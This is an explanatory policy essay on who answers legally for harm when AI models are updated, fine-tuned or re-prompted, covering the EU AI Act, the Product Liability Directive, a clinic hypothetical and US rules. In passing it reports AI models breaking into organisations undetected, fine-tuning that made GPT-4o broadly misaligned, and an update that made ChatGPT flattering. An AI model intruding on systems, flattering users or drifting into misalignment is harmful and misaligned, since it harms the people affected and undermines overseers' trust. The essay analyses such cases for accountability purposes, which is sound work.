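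The case for holding a company responsible for its chatbot's advice is strongest when the injured person can't tell which version caused the harm. Someone who received dangerous advice may know only the product's name and the approximate date. If the company is responsible for the advice itself, that person doesn't have to prove whether a prompt, a compiler or a new set of weights produced it. This works when the error is evident from the answer itself, as when Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist.

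A duty to answer for every harm works less well when a decision is wrong only by comparison. An applicant refused a loan by the new model sees an ordinary refusal. Only the lender has the old model's answer and the record of the error, either of which would show that something went wrong. People whose credit scores Equifax had set too low could not have discovered the faulty code from their own files. The duty does little for such people unless the company must also look for them and tell them.

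The reply is therefore right about whom an injured person should be able to approach first, and it lets people get help before anyone has worked out what caused the harm. It doesn't show that the company approached should bear the final cost, and it can't replace pressure on suppliers. It also depends on somebody noticing the harm. By the time Anthropic published its account, it had reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected the intrusion.

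## When does the law make whoever changed a model answer for it?

In the European Union, a company that substantially changes an AI system can take over the original maker's legal duties. The AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone is hurt, such as testing and documentation, and public authorities enforce them. The Product Liability Directive determines who compensates an injured person. Both laws use the term "substantial modification" for a change large enough that the law treats the product as new, or the person who made the change as its maker.

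### How a user becomes a provider

The AI Act's strictest rules concern high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some products that must already pass safety checks, such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. An organisation that only uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties. Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

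The Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues quote this definition in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025).

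The part about planning gives providers some control over whether a change counts as a substantial modification. Suppose two companies sell similar recruitment systems and retrain them every year on new applications. Only one company described the yearly retraining, and how much results could change, in its first assessment. The same small loss of accuracy could then be routine for that company and a substantial modification for the other. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice for providers. CERRE is a European research centre, and members such as Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series this paper belongs to.

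Article 25 of the Act determines when somebody else becomes the provider. According to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens to a deployer, distributor or other third party that does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

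A company can change a system's purpose without altering the model. In one of CERRE's examples, a company sends CVs and a job description to a general chatbot and gets back a ranked shortlist. That use makes the company the provider of a high-risk recruitment system.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since an amendment in July 2026, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. CERRE found no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change, so the original provider, which knows the system best, may never learn of it.

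None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The same amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirmed both dates on 3 December. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system released before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date (systems for public authorities have a separate rule). Providers of older systems will therefore have good reason to regard each update as minor.

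Whether a change counts as a substantial modification will also be open to argument. The Commission's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question in June 2026, and none seem to have appeared by early December. CERRE lists several changes to a recruitment system that the definition does not clearly include or exclude. An employer might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different groups, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu. The vendor might replace the language model inside the system with a newer one.

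### One third of the original computation

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that the definition above doesn't fit these models well, because a model meant for almost any task has no intended purpose to depart from.

In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. It does so when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission generally presumes such an effect if the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic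 risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*.

A short calculation shows how high this threshold is. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × *N* × *T* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *T* the number of tokens it trains on. Fine-tuning all the weights of the same model leaves *N* unchanged, so only the tokens matter. Suppose the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, and a vendor fine-tunes the model once on 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 3 million tokens. The vendor's share is

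3,000,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 = 1 / 5,000,000

The vendor would need 10 billion examples of that length to reach one third, yet 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o broadly misaligned.

The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high. Its *General FAQ* says modifiers should become providers only in exceptional circumstances, so that most fine-tuning stays free of these duties. Modifiers who do become providers usually have to document only their own changes. But if the model has systemic risk, they take on all the duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

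The threshold never applies to the original developer. If the developer trains its own model further, the result legally remains the same model, as the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. A developer can therefore change a model's behaviour greatly without creating a new one, but it keeps the provider's duties it already had for the old model.

### Compensation for a defective product

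The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if nobody was careless. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A directive binds states rather than companies, so if a state misses the deadline, an injured person there may temporarily have to rely on its older rules.

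Under the EU directive, software is a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so someone refused a loan because of a changed credit model has no claim under it.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product left their hands. But an AI company may keep changing its product for years after the sale, so it can't use this defence if the defect came from something within its control: software, an update, a missing safety update or a substantial modification. *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, a summary chart, lists these exceptions. Product Law Perspective (2026) applies them to a different defence, that the state of science at the time did not allow anyone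 to discover the defect. Article 11 of the directive applies them only to the defence about later defects.

The difference matters when an update breaks something through a hidden coupling. The company can still try to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but the standard is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the company knew. The argument should fail if a test of the complete release would have revealed the problem.

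Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. Where product-safety law defines a substantial modification, the directive uses that definition. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it changed the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and also created a new hazard or raised the risk. An update or an AI system's continuous learning can be a substantial modification, as DataGuidance explains. The modified product counts as newly supplied from the date of the change. An assistant that went on sale in October 2026 could therefore come under the new rules if an update in 2027 substantially modified it.

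The directive also makes cases easier to prove. If an injured person presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has, and presumes a defect if the company fails to comply. Where technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if the person shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. Disclosure helps most if the company kept a record of which model, prompt and settings produced the answer.

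An injured person doesn't have to prove which change made the product defective. Even repeated tests often can't show whether a prompt edit caused a particular dangerous answer. But if the assistant was unsafe both before and after the edit, and one company was responsible for both prompts, the patient can win without knowing whether the edit mattered. When several companies are liable for the same harm, the patient can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the companies divide it afterwards. The companies can't use a contract to limit what they owe the patient. The cause matters again when the company the patient is suing made only one of several changes.

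### The clinic case

Suppose a European clinic uses an assistant, sold as a medical device, that reads patients' messages and advises how urgently they need care. After a change, it tells a patient with chest pain to wait until Monday, and the patient is harmed. So that all the rules apply, assume the assistant is a high-risk system that went on sale after August 2028. The table shows who probably answers for the harm.

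| What changed | Provider under the AI Act | Liable under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The provider updated the assistant | The original provider | The original provider |
| (b) The clinic edited the prompt | The original provider, or the clinic if the edit was a substantial modification | The original provider, the clinic or both |
| (c) A vendor fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples | The vendor, if it substantially modified the assistant or sells it under its own name; otherwise the original provider | The vendor, perhaps with the original provider |

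With (a), the provider answers to the authorities whether or not its update was substantial. Whether it was substantial determines only if the provider had to repeat the conformity assessment. The provider also can't avoid paying the patient by showing that the assistant was safe when sold, because it controlled the update.

The position is less clear if the developer of the language model inside the assistant changed the model and the assistant's provider changed nothing. Further training by that developer doesn't create a new model under the Commission's guidelines, but it may still change a high-risk assistant enough to need a new assessment. According to CERRE, this may depend on whether the assistant's first assessment anticipated such an update. The patient may be able to claim from both companies. The directive also leaves other national claims in place, so the clinic could be liable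 for its own negligence, for example if it ignored earlier complaints.

With (b), the content of the edit matters. If the clinic had bought an assistant approved only for booking appointments and told it to give medical advice, the clinic would have changed the assistant's intended purpose and become the provider. If it had instead added "Keep every answer under 50 words", and this removed the advice to call an ambulance, the intended purpose would be unchanged. That edit would be a substantial modification only if it affected compliance, for instance with the accuracy requirements, and the provider had not planned for it. CERRE suggests that official guidance should cover revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, but a length limit doesn't do that.

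It is also uncertain whether the clinic made this edit outside the provider's control. Under the directive, a provider controls someone else's modification if it authorises or consents to it. A provider that offers a box for custom instructions has arguably consented to the instructions customers enter, but a court could find that this consent doesn't cover every possible instruction. The provider would be in a stronger position if it had warned customers that length limits could remove safety advice, or had prevented edits from affecting that advice.

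In (c), the vendor's computation is millions of times below the threshold, so the vendor does not become the provider of a new general-purpose model, but it can still become the provider of the high-risk assistant. Hacker and Holweg argue in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a new manufacturer under the directive, so that a modifier faces one test for both. Even without that rule, the vendor would probably be liable for a defect in the software it supplied, because the directive treats software developers as manufacturers.

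The liability of the original model's developer is harder to determine. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can give it the same input. If the original behaves well under standard tests, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation or to how the customer used the model. This is a useful first check, but it is limited in cases of emergent misalignment. In those cases the original model behaved well and the new training examples concerned only code, so the broad change in behaviour came from the combination of the two. Hacker and Holweg accept that the original developer may be liable if it failed to warn about known limitations. It remains an open question whether a model is defective because ordinary fine-tuning can make it dangerous.

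### Advance approval and bank guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device when it approves the device. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce each one, and why the device will remain safe and effective. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

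If the clinic's assistant were a device approved in the United States, such a plan could cover the provider's update, but it would not authorise changes by the clinic or an independent vendor. The plan determines only whether the maker needs fresh approval. Who pays an injured patient depends mainly on state law.

The three main federal bank regulators give advice instead of approving changes. On 17 April 2026 they replaced their long-standing guidance on model risk, the risk of losses or bad decisions from faulty or misused models. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models other than generative and agentic ones, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore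 applies to a large lender's conventional credit model but not to a generative chatbot that explains the model's decisions.

The guidance also has little force by itself. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying the guidance contains no "enforceable standards". A bank that departs from it faces criticism only if poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law, according to KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026). The agencies planned to ask for information about AI models, including generative ones. For now, a bank whose vendor updates a language model has to rely on its contract and general banking law.

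### Do the thresholds track behaviour?

The amount of training computation and the intended purpose are poor measures of how much a model's behaviour has changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flattering without giving it a new purpose, and two sentences in a system prompt lowered Claude Code's results without any training. A company could also use a great deal of computation on further training and get nearly the same answers as before.

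The purpose test has a good defence. A chatbot that summarises CVs for fun may produce the same text as one that decides who gets an interview, but the second can do far more harm, so it is reasonable to give more duties to the company that put the chatbot to the riskier use. But the test was never meant to detect changes in behaviour, so it doesn't help when the purpose stays the same and the behaviour gets worse.

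Part of the AI Act's definition concerns behaviour, since a drop in accuracy can affect compliance. But a company may learn of the drop only after making the change, or after someone gets hurt.

Regulators can reply that a company needs to know its duties before it starts. A vendor can estimate the computation for a fine-tuning run in advance, and an authority can check the figure later, but neither can know in advance what the model will do. In a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote that they knew of no technique developers could use to calculate how far a given amount of fine-tuning might shift behaviour, and they doubted that one would arrive soon.

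Pacchiardi and colleagues proposed two ways to measure the change afterwards. An assessor could compare the old and new models' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers to individual questions. Comparing scores would probably miss an update that made a model more flattering but left its abilities intact. Comparing answers would catch more, but it would also catch harmless changes, since even a new random seed can alter many individual answers. They left the threshold to policymakers, and suggested experiments to find out whether measures that are easier to obtain, such as computation and the amount of data, predict behavioural change.

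The reply justifies using a simple threshold to decide who must prepare documents before release, but it is a much weaker reason to use the same threshold for compensation. A court looks at a change after the harm, when there is evidence of how the model behaves, so it doesn't need to guess from the amount of computation used. Hacker and Holweg's proposal to align the two laws would be a mistake if it relied on computation alone, but their test also includes a structured search for new or increased risks. Such a search can still miss a hidden coupling because nobody knows to look for it.

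Change plans like the FDA's offer a better compromise. A maker can't predict how a retrained model will behave, but it can commit to tests that each version must pass, so the rules are known in advance and still concern behaviour. However, a plan is only as good as its tests, and it covers only one product.

CERRE gives an example of how a plan can fail even when everyone follows it. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and its score helps to set the anaesthetic advice and the ward alarms. Suppose the ward system sets sensitive alarms for patients with a risk above 10%. An elderly patient who scored 12% before an update scores 9% after it, so the alarm becomes less sensitive. The new score is more accurate, but the patient is less safe, because the ward system's designers chose 10% to suit the old scores and nobody has changed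 it since. The vendor of the risk system had declared the update in advance and improved its product, so it probably made no substantial modification.

CERRE finds no clear rule for who should answer for this. The vendor of the risk score could have warned the others, the vendor of the ward system could have monitored its inputs, and the hospital chose to connect the two systems. Only the hospital is certain to know about every connection, so it is the natural party to test the whole chain, but it may have the least technical knowledge and no access to the models.

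A series of small updates can escape the rules in a similar way. Suppose a plan allows each new version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version before. A system that starts at 95% can then fall to 90% in five updates without breaking the limit. Comparing every version with the one originally assessed would stop the decline at the second update. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks of whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that these would add to companies' costs.
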